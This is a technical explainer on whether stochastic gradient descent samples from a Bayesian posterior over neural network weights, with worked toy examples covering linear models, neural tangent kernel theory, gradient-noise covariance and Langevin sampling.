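# Does stochastic gradient descent sample from the solutions available in weight space?

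## What it means for training to sample solutions

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training uses examples, such as images with their correct labels, and a loss, which is a number that grows as the network's outputs depart from the labels. An algorithm changes the weights little by little until the loss is small. The usual algorithm is stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or one of its variants. It starts from random weights, uses a random portion of the data at each step, and finishes at one setting of the weights, although a great many other settings would fit the same examples.

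Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) involves chance, so we can ask how likely training is to produce each possible solution. Bayesian inference, the standard statistical rule for distributing belief over candidate explanations, also assigns each solution a probability, and the two sets of probabilities may differ. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) call the relation between SGD and Bayesian sampling a long-standing open question. The question is hard partly because "SGD samples solutions" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

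### How SGD moves through weight space

Write $w$ for the complete list of weights. Each $w$ is one point in weight space. If $\ell_i(w)$ is the loss on example $i$, the loss on all $n$ training examples is

$$L(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(w).$$

The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Computing it takes a pass through all the data, so SGD draws a small random batch $S_t$ of $B$ examples and steps against the gradient on that batch alone:

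$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\hat g_t(w_t),\qquad \hat g_t(w)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i\in S_t}\nabla \ell_i(w).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which scales the step, and $B$ is the batch size. The average of $\hat g_t$ over all possible batches equals the true gradient. The gradient noise is the difference between $\hat g_t$ on a particular batch and the true gradient. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) treats this noise as Gaussian with covariance proportional to $1/B$.

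The learning rate matters too, because a longer step increases the effect of gradient error on the weights. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) combines the learning rate $\eta$, the number of training examples $n$ and the batch size $B$ into a noise scale, $g=\eta(n/B-1)$, which is roughly $\eta n/B$ for small batches. With 1,000 examples and a learning rate of 1, batches of 30 give a noise scale of about 32. A batch of all 1,000 gives a noise scale of zero, and the method becomes ordinary gradient descent.

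The randomness in a training run comes from the initialization $w_0$, which is usually drawn from a simple Gaussian distribution, and from the sequence of batches. Once both are fixed, the update formula determines the whole run.

### Why many solutions fit the same data

Suppose a model with two weights predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and has one training example, the input $(1,1)$ with target 2. Every pair of weights that sums to 2 fits this example perfectly. For the new input $(1,0)$, the prediction is $w_1$, which can be any number. Any linear model with more weights than data points likewise has infinitely many weight settings that reach zero error, as Wilson (2025) points out in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. Such models are called overparameterized.

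Some of this multiplicity is harmless in a neural network. Smith and Le mention that permuting a network's hidden units (its internal computing elements) doesn't change the function it computes, so every solution has many exact duplicates elsewhere in weight space. The solutions of interest agree on the training data but disagree on other inputs.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of networks that perform equally well on familiar data but disagree on new inputs. The researchers trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to accept or reject strings of brackets. The strings to accept had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and were properly nested, while the strings to reject had neither property. A network could therefore succeed by counting brackets or by checking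 the nesting. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on fresh strings like those in training. The researchers then tested strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers of each bracket but are not properly nested. Sixty-six networks accepted all of these, as the counting rule requires, while 28 rejected at least nine in ten. Another 18 decided by the first bracket alone, and the rest fit none of these patterns. The variation was not all due to chance, because the networks also differed in depth and in weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and both had a strong effect.

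Wilson also cautions that large language models are often not overparameterized, so they may be unable to fit their training data perfectly. The problem remains, because underspecification does not require perfect fits. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) defines a training procedure as underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar error on the training distribution. A "solution" is therefore a weight setting that fits the training data to some stated standard, often but not necessarily zero training error.

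### The Bayesian quantities

A Bayesian account begins before the data arrive, with a prior $p(w)$ over weight settings. Since many settings compute the same function, the prior over weights implies a prior over functions. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, write the parameter-function map as $w\mapsto f_w$, which sends each weight setting to the function it computes. The prior probability of a function $f$ is then

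$$P(f)=\int \mathbf 1[f_w=f]\;p(w)\,dw,$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement inside holds and 0 otherwise. In practical terms, if one draws a million random networks and 5,000 of them compute $f$, then $P(f)$ is about 0.005. This is the volume of the set of weights that compute $f$, with volume measured by prior probability and not by ordinary length or area.

The likelihood $p(D\mid w)$ is the probability that the weights $w$ give to the observed training data $D$. When the loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct labels, the likelihood is $e^{-nL(w)}$. Mingard and colleagues use a stricter version, which is 1 if the function gets every training label right and 0 otherwise. In either case Bayes' theorem gives the posterior,

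$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)},\qquad p(D)=\int p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\,dw.$$

The denominator $p(D)$ is the marginal likelihood, also known as the evidence. With the all-or-nothing likelihood, it is the total prior probability of the functions that fit the training data, and each such function has posterior probability $P(f)/p(D)$. These functions therefore differ in posterior probability only because their prior probabilities differ. One could in principle sample from this posterior by generating random weights and discarding every draw that fails to fit the training data.

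Comparisons with SGD often need one more knob. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, give the tempered posterior as

$$p_\beta(w\mid D)\;\propto\;p(w)\,e^{-n\beta L(w)}.$$

For a log-probability loss, $\beta=1$ gives the ordinary posterior. A larger $\beta$ concentrates the distribution around low-loss weights, and a smaller one spreads it out. Because $\beta$ can vary, "SGD samples a tempered posterior" is a weaker claim than "SGD samples the posterior", unless something other than the fit determines $\beta$.

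To predict the output $y$ for a new input $x$, a full Bayesian treatment consults every weight setting in proportion to its posterior probability:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw.$$

Bayesian model averaging combines predictions from the whole posterior over weights. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, describe ordinary training as a crude substitute that replaces the posterior with a single spike at the most probable weights. Smith and Le explain that the negative logarithm of a Gaussian prior is a penalty on squared weights, so minimizing the penalized loss finds the posterior's highest point. Most of the probability may lie elsewhere, because a tall, narrow peak can hold less total mass than a low, wide plateau. Wilson and Izmailov argue that solutions that generalize well tend to influence the average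 through their mass rather than their height.

### One draw is not an average

Suppose that exactly three functions fit the training data, with prior probabilities 0.005, 0.003 and 0.002. Under the all-or-nothing likelihood, the marginal likelihood is the sum of these priors, 0.01. Dividing each prior by this sum gives posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each function also assigns a probability to some future event.

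| Hypothesis | Prior | Posterior | Probability of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.003 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The Bayesian average is $0.5\times0.9+0.3\times0.1+0.2\times0.1=0.50$. Keeping only the most probable hypothesis always gives a prediction of 0.9. Drawing one hypothesis at random from the posterior gives 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half.

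The mean forecast over many random draws is 0.50, but a single draw does not provide that average. If the event happens half the time, a forecast of 0.50 has an expected squared error of 0.25, while forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 each have an error of 0.41. Recovering the average requires taking many draws and combining their predictions, which is the idea behind treating deep ensembles (several separately trained networks with averaged outputs) as approximate Bayesian averaging.

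Yes-or-no classification has standard terms for describing this gap. *When are ensembles really effective?* (2023) calls the average error of a single classifier drawn from the posterior the Gibbs error, and the error of the posterior's majority vote the Bayes error. If three equally probable classifiers are each wrong on a different third of the inputs, the Gibbs error is one third and the Bayes error is zero, because two correct votes always outnumber the wrong one. The majority vote can also do worse than the average draw, but *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) shows that the Bayes error is at most twice the Gibbs error. This follows because wherever the majority is wrong, classifiers with at least half of the posterior probability are wrong too.

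So even if SGD drew perfectly from the posterior, a trained network would not necessarily predict as a Bayesian would. The difference depends on how much the solutions in the posterior disagree. If A, B and C agreed about the event, averaging them, choosing the favourite and drawing one at random would all give the same prediction. Wilson and Izmailov hold that modern networks usually have many good solutions that disagree.

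### Three questions for the evidence

**Does one run explore many solutions over time?** This question compares the posterior with the places a single run visits. Gradient noise keeps the run moving, and without it the weights would descend to a minimum and stay there. Mandt and colleagues describe SGD with a constant learning rate as moving toward an optimum and then bouncing around near it, and they propose using the bouncing as a sampler. Their analysis assumes that the run stays where the loss is close to quadratic. They also note that the time to escape from a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier around it, so a run may sample one basin thoroughly and never reach another. Hitchcock and Hoogland also distinguish local from global sampling. Even for algorithms that deliberately add noise to the gradient to sample the posterior, they find that the existing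 proofs of global convergence depend on conditions that probably fail for neural networks. In the example above, a run that explored all three hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probabilities would predict 0.9 at about half of its late steps. Its final weights would still give only one prediction, and the common practice of lowering the learning rate towards zero ends the exploration.

**Are the end points of many runs distributed like a posterior?** This concerns repeated training on the same data, with new random choices each time. Mingard and colleagues define the relevant probability as

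$$P_{\mathrm{SGD}}(f\mid D)=\int\!\!\int \mathbf 1[f_{w_T}=f]\;P(w_T\mid w_0,D)\,p_0(w_0)\,dw_0\,dw_T,$$

where $p_0$ is the distribution of starting weights and $w_T$ is the point at which training stops. Both sources of randomness enter, the initialization through $p_0(w_0)$ and the gradient noise through $P(w_T\mid w_0,D)$. Full-batch descent, with no noise at all, would still produce a spread of end points.

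The definition doesn't require this spread to match the posterior. The posterior measures how many weight settings are solutions of a given kind, while $P_{\mathrm{SGD}}$ measures how many starting points lead to them. For example, suppose a model has one weight, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. Settings from 0.1 to 0.3 fit the data and compute function A, settings from 0.8 to 0.9 fit the data and compute function B, and a ridge in the loss at 0.4 separates them. A has twice the volume of B, so its posterior probability is two thirds. But plain gradient descent from a uniformly random start ends at A only 40% of the time, because 40% of the starting points lie on A's side of the ridge. A match between the two distributions therefore has to be found empirically or proved for a special case, such as linear models in which suitable training gives exact posterior samples.

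The same toy example shows why the distribution of functions one run visits over time can differ from the distribution of end points across many runs. A noisy run that never crosses the ridge visits only one function, while a thousand such runs from different starting points visit both. The two distributions would match if the noise carried runs across the ridge often enough that their starting points no longer mattered.

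Experiments so far suggest that initialization and data order matter about equally. When Li and colleagues varied only one of them and held the other settings fixed, either change could shift accuracy on the new bracket strings by more than 90 percentage points in the extreme case, and the two had similar effects overall. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a similar result for a language model with 300 million weights. The standard deviation of the final loss between runs was 0.0076 when only the initialization varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Each figure comes from five runs, too few to rank the sources. If the two sources contributed independently, varying both would have given a standard deviation of about 0.0105. The lower observed value weakly suggests that either source alone is enough to produce most of the variation.

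A perfect posterior sampler would give different answers on different runs whenever the posterior is spread over several functions, so variation between runs is not in itself evidence against Bayesian sampling. The test is whether training finds each function with a frequency that matches its posterior probability. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a forum post about how much the details of training shape the final model, associates consistent outcomes across runs with being able to reason in terms of priors and updates, but Bayesian sampling does not require that consistency.

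A single weight setting computes a single function, so formally one training run ends with one hypothesis. That function might still contain several rules and weight each rule's output by how well it accounts for the data. In the example, such a network would predict 0.50 on every run. This weighting doesn't require random initialization or random batches, since full-batch descent from a fixed start could produce it, although the initialization might influence which rules the network learns. An output of 0.50 wouldn't prove that a network combines rules this way, because it could have learned another rule that gives even odds by itself.

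The bracket experiments suggest that one network can contain more than one rule. The 18 networks that judged new strings by the first bracket could not have used that rule on familiar strings, where it gets half of the negative examples wrong, so they must have also contained another rule that worked there. Li and colleagues suspect that the first-bracket rule is left over from early training and that the network learned to suppress it only on familiar input. A network must contain more than one rule to weigh hypotheses, but Bayesian weighing would also require each rule's influence to depend on the strength of the evidence for it.

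## Theory of simple models in which training samples a posterior

In a linear model, ordinary training can produce an exact posterior sample if the starting weights are drawn at random from the prior and training continues until the model fits the data perfectly. All the variation between runs then comes from the starting weights. Other theory concerns a single long run, in which gradient noise keeps the weights moving around a minimum. This noise can also make the weights follow a posterior, but usually only with a learning rate tuned for that purpose, separately for each direction in weight space.

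### Linear models that start from the prior

Suppose a model predicts $\phi(x)^\top w$, where $\phi(x)$ is a fixed list of features of the input. Write $\Phi$ for the matrix with one row of features per training example and $y$ for the list of targets, so that a perfect fit means $\Phi w=y$. The model has more weights than examples, and the rows of $\Phi$ are linearly independent. Under the prior, the weights are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Training starts at a draw $w_0$ from this prior and follows the gradient of the squared error. With the usual factor of one half, the gradient on example $i$ is

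$$\nabla \ell_i(w)=\big(\phi(x_i)^\top w-y_i\big)\,\phi(x_i).$$

This is a multiple of the example's own feature vector, so every step stays within the span of the training features. Split the weights into a part $u$ inside this span and a part $v$ perpendicular to it. Training changes $u$ and leaves $v$ alone. Since $v$ has no effect on predictions for the training examples, a perfect fit determines $u$ completely, and the run ends at

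$$w_\infty=\Phi^\top(\Phi\Phi^\top)^{-1}y+v_0,$$

where $v_0$ is the perpendicular part of the starting weights.

Bayes' theorem gives the same distribution. A Gaussian with equal variance in every direction has independent components along perpendicular directions, so $u$ and $v$ are independent under the prior. If the targets contain no noise, conditioning on the data means requiring $\Phi w=y$, which fixes $u$ at the first term above and doesn't constrain $v$. So $v$ keeps its prior distribution in the posterior, exactly as it does in training. Matthews, Hron and colleagues named the procedure in *Sample-then-optimize posterior sampling for Bayesian linear models*, a paper for the 2017 workshop *Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference*.

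The two-weight model $f=w_1+w_2$ with target 2 illustrates the proof. The gradient is the same for both weights, so training adds equal amounts to each and never changes their difference. A run that starts at $(0.5,-0.3)$ has a sum of 0.2, which is 1.8 too small. Training adds 0.9 to each weight and ends at $(1.4,0.6)$, keeping the difference at 0.8. Over many runs, the difference $w_1-w_2$ keeps its prior distribution, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2. The final $w_1$ equals 1 plus half the difference, so it has mean 1 and variance 0.5. Conditioning the prior on $w_1+w_2=2$ gives the same mean and variance. The prediction for the new input $(1,0)$ is $w_1$. The data alone allow it to take any value, but separate training runs sample it from this distribution.

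The proof also applies to SGD, because a small-batch gradient is still a combination of training feature vectors. If SGD reaches a perfect fit, it ends at the same $w_\infty$ as full-batch descent from the same start. Gradient noise therefore changes the path the weights take but does not add to the spread of end points.

The match depends on the prior and the optimizer having the same geometry. Suppose $w_1$ has prior variance 4 and $w_2$ still has variance 1. The posterior mean of $w_1$ is then 1.6, because the more uncertain weight should absorb more of the correction, and its posterior variance is 0.8. Gradient descent still splits the correction equally, so its final $w_1$ has mean 1 and variance 1.25. Making each weight's learning rate proportional to its prior variance restores the match. Ordinary weight decay also breaks the match, because it shrinks the difference between the weights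 toward zero and every run ends near $(1,1)$.

If the targets are noisy, a perfect fit is no longer the right goal. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, describe the remedy, which comes from earlier work on reinforcement learning. Each run adds fresh noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the targets and pays a penalty for moving away from its own starting weights. The minimum of this modified loss is

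$$w=w_0+\Phi^\top(\Phi\Phi^\top+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}(y+\varepsilon-\Phi w_0),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the added noise. With $\sigma^2=1$, the two-weight model ends with $w_1$ at mean 2/3 and variance 2/3, again the exact posterior values. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) derives a formula of this kind directly from the rules for conditioning Gaussians and shows that it is equivalent to sample-then-optimize. Ordinary training includes neither the noise on the targets nor the pull toward the start, so the exact result for unmodified training belongs to the noiseless case.

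### Very wide networks

A very wide neural network trains almost as if it were linear in its weights. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) prove this in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* for squared loss and a learning rate below a threshold. As the width grows, the network's outputs throughout training approach those of a linear approximation around the starting weights. Each weight moves very little, but the small movements add up to a finite change in the output.

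Whether the trained network is a posterior sample depends on two kernels, which are functions that relate the network's outputs at two inputs. The first, $K(x,x')$, is the covariance of the two outputs over random starting weights. It describes the prior, because the starting function of an infinitely wide network is a draw from a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The second is the neural tangent kernel $\Theta(x,x')$, the inner product of the output's gradients at the two inputs. It measures how far a training step that changes the output at $x'$ also changes the output at $x$. Write $X$ for the training inputs and $f_0$ for the starting function. Training to a perfect fit gives

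$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(y-f_0(X)\big).$$

Replacing $\Theta$ with $K$ in this formula would turn the prior draw $f_0$ into an exact posterior sample. The two corrections are the same if the kernels are proportional.

$K$ and $\Theta$ are proportional when only the last layer trains. The earlier layers then act as fixed random features, the model is linear in the weights that change, and the earlier proof applies. When all layers train, $\Theta$ also includes a contribution from the earlier layers, which $K$ lacks. Suppose $K$ equals 1 at the training input, 1 at a test input and 0.5 between them, while $\Theta$ has corresponding values of 2, 2 and 1.2. With a target of 2, the trained networks' predictions at the test input are Gaussian with mean 1.2 and variance 0.76. This distribution matches neither the posterior with prior covariance $K$, which has mean 1.0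 and variance 0.75, nor the posterior with prior covariance $\Theta$, which has mean 1.2 and variance 1.28.

Lee and colleagues conclude that training all layers doesn't, in general, sample the posterior of any probabilistic model. They note one possible exception, networks with no biases and an identity activation function, for which the kernels are proportional. To check the theory at finite width, they trained 100 networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 units each on 128 examples. The mean and spread of the predictions followed the formula closely throughout training. The exact Bayesian prediction was similar but noticeably different.

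He and colleagues correct the mismatch in this limit by adding to each network an untrainable random function with covariance $\Theta-K$. The starting functions then have covariance $\Theta$, and training all layers produces exact samples from the posterior with that prior. In the example, the predictive variance rises from 0.76 to 1.28. They prove more generally that the modified ensembles make more cautious predictions than standard ones. *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) applies related theory to an already trained network, using an ensemble of linear approximations to it. For certain loss functions, training that ensemble by gradient descent samples a Gaussian process posterior.

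These results hold where the network's internal features barely change during training. Lee and colleagues found good agreement between a wide image classifier and its linear approximation on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. But they caution that some layers of modern networks may operate far from this regime. The theory is therefore not enough to determine whether the end points of ordinary networks resemble a posterior. That requires experiments that retrain the same network many times.

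### Gradient noise near a minimum

For a single long run, the natural starting point is the neighbourhood of one minimum. Place the minimum at $w=0$ and approximate the average loss there by $\tfrac12 w^\top Hw$. The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures in different directions. Let the gradient of a single example have covariance $C$ around its mean, so a batch of $B$ examples has noise covariance $C/B$. An SGD step with a constant learning rate $\eta$ is then

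$$w_{t+1}=(I-\eta H)w_t-\eta\,\xi_t,\qquad \operatorname{Cov}(\xi_t)=C/B.$$

The first term pulls the weights toward the minimum, and the second scatters them. If $\Sigma_t$ is the covariance of the weights after $t$ steps, one more step gives

$$\Sigma_{t+1}=(I-\eta H)\Sigma_t(I-\eta H)+\frac{\eta^2}{B}C.$$

In the long run the covariance stops changing. Setting both sides equal to $\Sigma$, expanding the product and dividing by $\eta$ leaves

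$$H\Sigma+\Sigma H=\frac{\eta}{B}C+\eta H\Sigma H.$$

Since $\Sigma$ is itself proportional to $\eta$ at small learning rates, the last term is of order $\eta^2$. Dropping it gives the stationary covariance to first order:

$$H\Sigma+\Sigma H=\frac{\eta}{B}C.$$

Along a direction with curvature $h$ and noise variance $c$, the weights reach a stationary variance of $\eta c/(2Bh)$. *Asymptotic analyses of stochastic gradient descent* (Bach, 2026) also gives the exact variance, $\eta c/[Bh(2-\eta h)]$, when the noise doesn't depend on the weights and its covariance commutes with the Hessian. The influence of the starting point decays at the same rate as in noiseless gradient descent, while the variance from the noise grows to this level. As the learning rate $\eta$ goes to zero, the stationary distribution becomes Gaussian.

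A posterior near the same minimum has a different covariance. For a log-probability loss with the prior included, its covariance is $(nH)^{-1}$, so its variance is smaller in steep directions. SGD's variance also depends on the noise. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) explicitly makes the common assumption that $C$ is proportional to $H$. For a log-probability loss, $C$ and $H$ are equal on average at the best weights if the model is correct.

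Suppose two directions have curvatures of 100 and 1, with $C=H$, $\eta=0.001$, $B=5$ and $n=10{,}000$. SGD's variance is $\eta/(2B)=0.0001$ in both directions because the curvature cancels out. The posterior variance is 0.000001 in the steep direction and 0.0001 in the flat one. SGD's variance happens to match the posterior's in the flat direction but is 100 times too large in the steep one. Bach's exact formula raises the steep variance by only about 5%, so the small-step approximation isn't the reason for the mismatch.

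The time it takes for the starting point to stop mattering also varies with curvature. Deviations shrink by a factor of about $1-\eta h$ per step, so the relaxation time is roughly $1/(\eta h)$, which is 10 steps in the steep direction and 1,000 in the flat one. A direction with curvature 0.0001 would need about 10 million steps, or 5,000 passes through the data. After a run of ordinary length, the position in that direction would still depend on the starting point, whatever the eventual stationary distribution.

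Peyré (2026), in *The covariance of SGD iterates*, explains the equal variances for least-squares regression. Steeper directions pull the weights back more strongly but also receive more noise, and the two effects cancel to first order. He stresses that the cancellation depends on the noise model, which here assumes a correct linear model, constant observation noise and a fresh example at every step. The cancellation fails at higher order because the curvature varies from example to example, which adds noise when the weights are away from the optimum.

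The added noise can matter at ordinary learning rates. With one Gaussian feature of variance 1, observation noise of variance 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and squared loss defined without the factor of one half, the first-order approximation gives a variance of 0.1. Treating the curvature as constant gives about 0.111, and Peyré's exact equation gives about 0.143. The shape of the distribution can change too. In a continuous-time model of one-dimensional regression, *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) derives a stationary distribution with power-law tails, whose exponent depends on the learning rate and batch size. The posterior for ordinary Gaussian regression has much thinner tails.

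Bach adds that when the loss isn't quadratic, even the mean of the stationary distribution differs from the optimum by an amount proportional to the learning rate. He also points out that the theory assumes small steps, while practitioners usually want large ones.

### Matching the noise to a posterior

Mandt and colleagues asked how to choose SGD's settings so that its stationary distribution comes as close as possible to a posterior. Their analysis assumes Gaussian noise, a nearly quadratic loss, a noise covariance that is constant in the region the run visits, and steps small enough for a continuous-time approximation. The comparison also requires noise in every direction, because otherwise SGD's stationary distribution would have zero width in some directions where the posterior has width.

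Under these assumptions, SGD with one learning rate samples the posterior exactly only if the noise is isotropic, meaning that it has the same variance $c$ in every direction and no correlation between directions. Substituting the posterior covariance into the stationary equation shows why:

$$H\frac{H^{-1}}{n}+\frac{H^{-1}}{n}H=\frac{2}{n}I=\frac{\eta}{B}C.$$

The left side is a multiple of the identity matrix, so $C$ must be one too, and the learning rate must be $2B/(nc)$. For other noise, Mandt and colleagues derive the single rate that minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two distributions, from SGD's distribution to the posterior. It is

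$$\eta^*=\frac{2B}{n}\,\frac{d}{\operatorname{tr}C},$$

where $d$ is the number of weights and $\operatorname{tr}C$ is the total noise variance.

In the two-direction example, the best learning rate is about 0.00002, one fiftieth of the original. SGD then has a variance of about 0.000002 in both directions, which is twice the posterior variance in the steep direction and one fiftieth of that in the flat direction. The best single rate fits the steep direction more closely because this divergence heavily penalizes placing probability where the posterior has little.

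SGD can match the posterior exactly if a matrix replaces the single learning rate. Mandt and colleagues show that this matrix is $(2B/n)C^{-1}$, which makes steps smaller in noisier directions. In the example, the learning rate becomes 0.00001 in the steep direction and 0.001 in the flat one. The variances are then 0.000001 and 0.0001, as in the posterior. Momentum, which carries part of each step over to the next, can't produce this match because it changes the overall size of the stationary covariance but not its shape.

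In tests on small models, including linear regression on wine-quality data, the theory's predicted covariance closely matched the spread of the actual weights. The full covariance matrix is impractical for large networks because its size grows with the square of the number of weights. The result shows that SGD can act as a local posterior sampler when its settings are chosen for that purpose, but it gives no reason to expect the same from settings chosen for speed or accuracy.

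### Langevin sampling adds its own noise

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011, starts from the opposite end. It adds artificial noise to SGD, of exactly the size that posterior sampling requires. Let $U(w)$ be the negative log of the posterior, up to a constant, and $\widehat{\nabla U}$ its estimate from a small batch. Each step is

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\delta\,\widehat{\nabla U}(w_t)+\sqrt{2\delta}\,z_t,$$

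where $\delta$ is the step size and $z_t$ is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every direction. The added noise is isotropic, while the pull toward the minimum is stronger in steep directions, so the weights spread less there. Without batch noise, the stationary covariance at small steps is $(nH)^{-1}$, the same as the posterior's.

In the running example, batch noise adds an error of about $1000\delta$ to the variance in each direction. Keeping this error below 10% in the steep direction requires a $\delta$ of about $10^{-10}$, which corresponds to an ordinary SGD learning rate of 0.000001. Relaxation in the flat direction then takes a million steps, compared with 1,000 for SGD at its original rate.

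| Method | Variance, steep direction | Variance, flat direction | Relaxation, steep (steps) | Relaxation, flat (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | – | – |
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 10 | 1,000 |
| SGD, best single rate | 0.000002 | 0.000002 | 500 | 50,000 |
| SGD, one rate per direction | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Langevin, $\delta=10^{-10}$ | 0.0000011 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

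*Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off in general. With a fixed step size, Langevin sampling settles on a biased version of the posterior. Exact averages require steps that shrink toward zero, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. As the steps shrink, exploration slows. In the paper's regression experiments with 50 weights, Langevin sampling also became unstable as the step size grew. The paper's alternative moves each weight up or down by a fixed amount and uses the gradient only to set the probability of each direction, which limits the error a noisy batch can cause.

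Langevin sampling has a temperature that multiplies the variance of the injected noise. *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (2024) treats gradient descent methods as the zero-temperature limit of these samplers. Adding the injected noise back turns a deep ensemble into parallel samplers that converge to the posterior. Ordinary SGD lacks this injected noise, and its own noise comes from the data and has a different distribution.

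### Temperature and the choice between minima

If SGD's own noise were isotropic, one number would describe its departure from the posterior. With $C=cI$, the stationary covariance is

$$\Sigma=\frac{\eta c}{2B}H^{-1}=T\,(nH)^{-1},\qquad T=\frac{\eta n c}{2B}.$$

This is a tempered posterior with $\beta=1/T$, so $T=1$ gives the ordinary posterior. The temperature $T$ is proportional to Smith and Le's noise scale.

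Ordinary training doesn't ensure that $T = 1$. If the data set grows while the learning rate and batch size stay fixed, the posterior narrows but SGD's spread stays the same. With a million examples instead of 10,000, the posterior variances in the running example would fall by a factor of 100, while SGD's would remain at 0.0001. The noise in that example also isn't isotropic, so no single temperature applies. With 10,000 examples, SGD's effective temperature is 100 in the steep direction and 1 in the flat one.

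Smith and Le extend the idea from the spread around one minimum to the choice between minima. They approximate a minimum's evidence, meaning the total posterior mass around it up to a common factor, by

$$\exp\Big\{-\Big(E_0+\tfrac12\sum_i\ln\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda}\Big)\Big\}.$$

Here $E_0$ is the total loss at the minimum, including the penalty from the prior, $\lambda_i$ are the curvatures of that total loss, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the prior. Lower loss raises the evidence and higher curvature reduces it. A Langevin sampler at temperature 1 that runs long enough to cross the barriers between minima visits each minimum in proportion to its evidence.

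Suppose two minima differ in curvature along only one direction. The narrow one has 100 times the curvature, which makes it a tenth as wide, but its total loss is lower by 2. At temperature 1, the narrow minimum has about 42% of the probability. At temperature 10, its share falls to 11% because the difference in loss matters less. At temperature 0.1, it has almost all of the probability. Smith and Le propose that small-batch noise similarly moves SGD away from sharp minima. Since too much noise would prevent a good fit, they predict that an intermediate batch size gives the best test accuracy.

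Their experiments support the prediction about batch size. They trained a network with one layer of 800 hidden units on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, and test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size. The best batch size was proportional to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude. It also grew in proportion to the size of the training set once the set exceeded about 20,000 images. One would expect both relations if the noise scale controls the outcome.

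The relations give weaker support to the claim that SGD selects minima by posterior mass. Any mechanism that depends on $\eta n/B$ and works best at a moderate value would produce the same scaling. The Langevin argument also requires isotropic and constant noise, and Smith and Le acknowledge that SGD's noise is neither. In a separate experiment with logistic regression, they varied the strength of the prior and found that the Bayesian evidence tracked performance on new data. That model has a single minimum, so the result bears on how well the Bayesian evidence predicts generalization but doesn't show whether SGD selects minima by it. The approximation also fails for minima with zero curvature in some directions, which are common in neural networks and need a different theory.

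### Unequal noise changes the effective loss

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, describe the stationary distribution when the noise differs between directions. They write it as

$$\rho(w)\propto e^{-2B\,\Phi(w)/\eta},$$

where the potential $\Phi$ is a function that is low where SGD spends most of its time. Over time, SGD's distribution minimizes the average of $\Phi$ minus $\eta/(2B)$ times the entropy, a measure of spread. They call this variational inference, the fitting of a distribution to a target by minimizing a measure of mismatch. The potential equals the training loss only if the noise is isotropic.

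In the running example, the loss is $\tfrac12(100w_1^2+w_2^2)$, a long narrow valley. SGD's variance is the same in both directions, so its potential is $\tfrac12(w_1^2+w_2^2)$, a round bowl. SGD samples from a distribution of the usual exponential form, but with this potential in place of the loss. For a nonlinear network, the lowest points of the potential can also shift, so that the places SGD visits most often aren't minima of the training loss.

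Unequal noise can also make the weights circulate. Near a minimum, Chaudhari and Soatto's decomposition amounts to

$$H\Sigma=\frac{\eta}{2B}(C+Q),$$

where $Q$ is antisymmetric, so that swapping its rows and columns reverses its sign. Adding this equation to its transpose cancels $Q$ and recovers the stationary covariance equation. $Q$ therefore describes motion that the covariance can't reveal, a tendency to go round the minimum in one direction. For two directions with curvatures $h_1$ and $h_2$,

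$$Q_{12}=C_{12}\,\frac{h_1-h_2}{h_1+h_2}.$$

Circulation requires the two directions to have different curvatures and correlated noise. In the running example, $C=H$ has no such correlation, so the potential changes but there is no circulation. The altered potential counts against sampling, but circulation alone doesn't, because a true posterior sampler can also circulate as long as the motion leaves the posterior unchanged.

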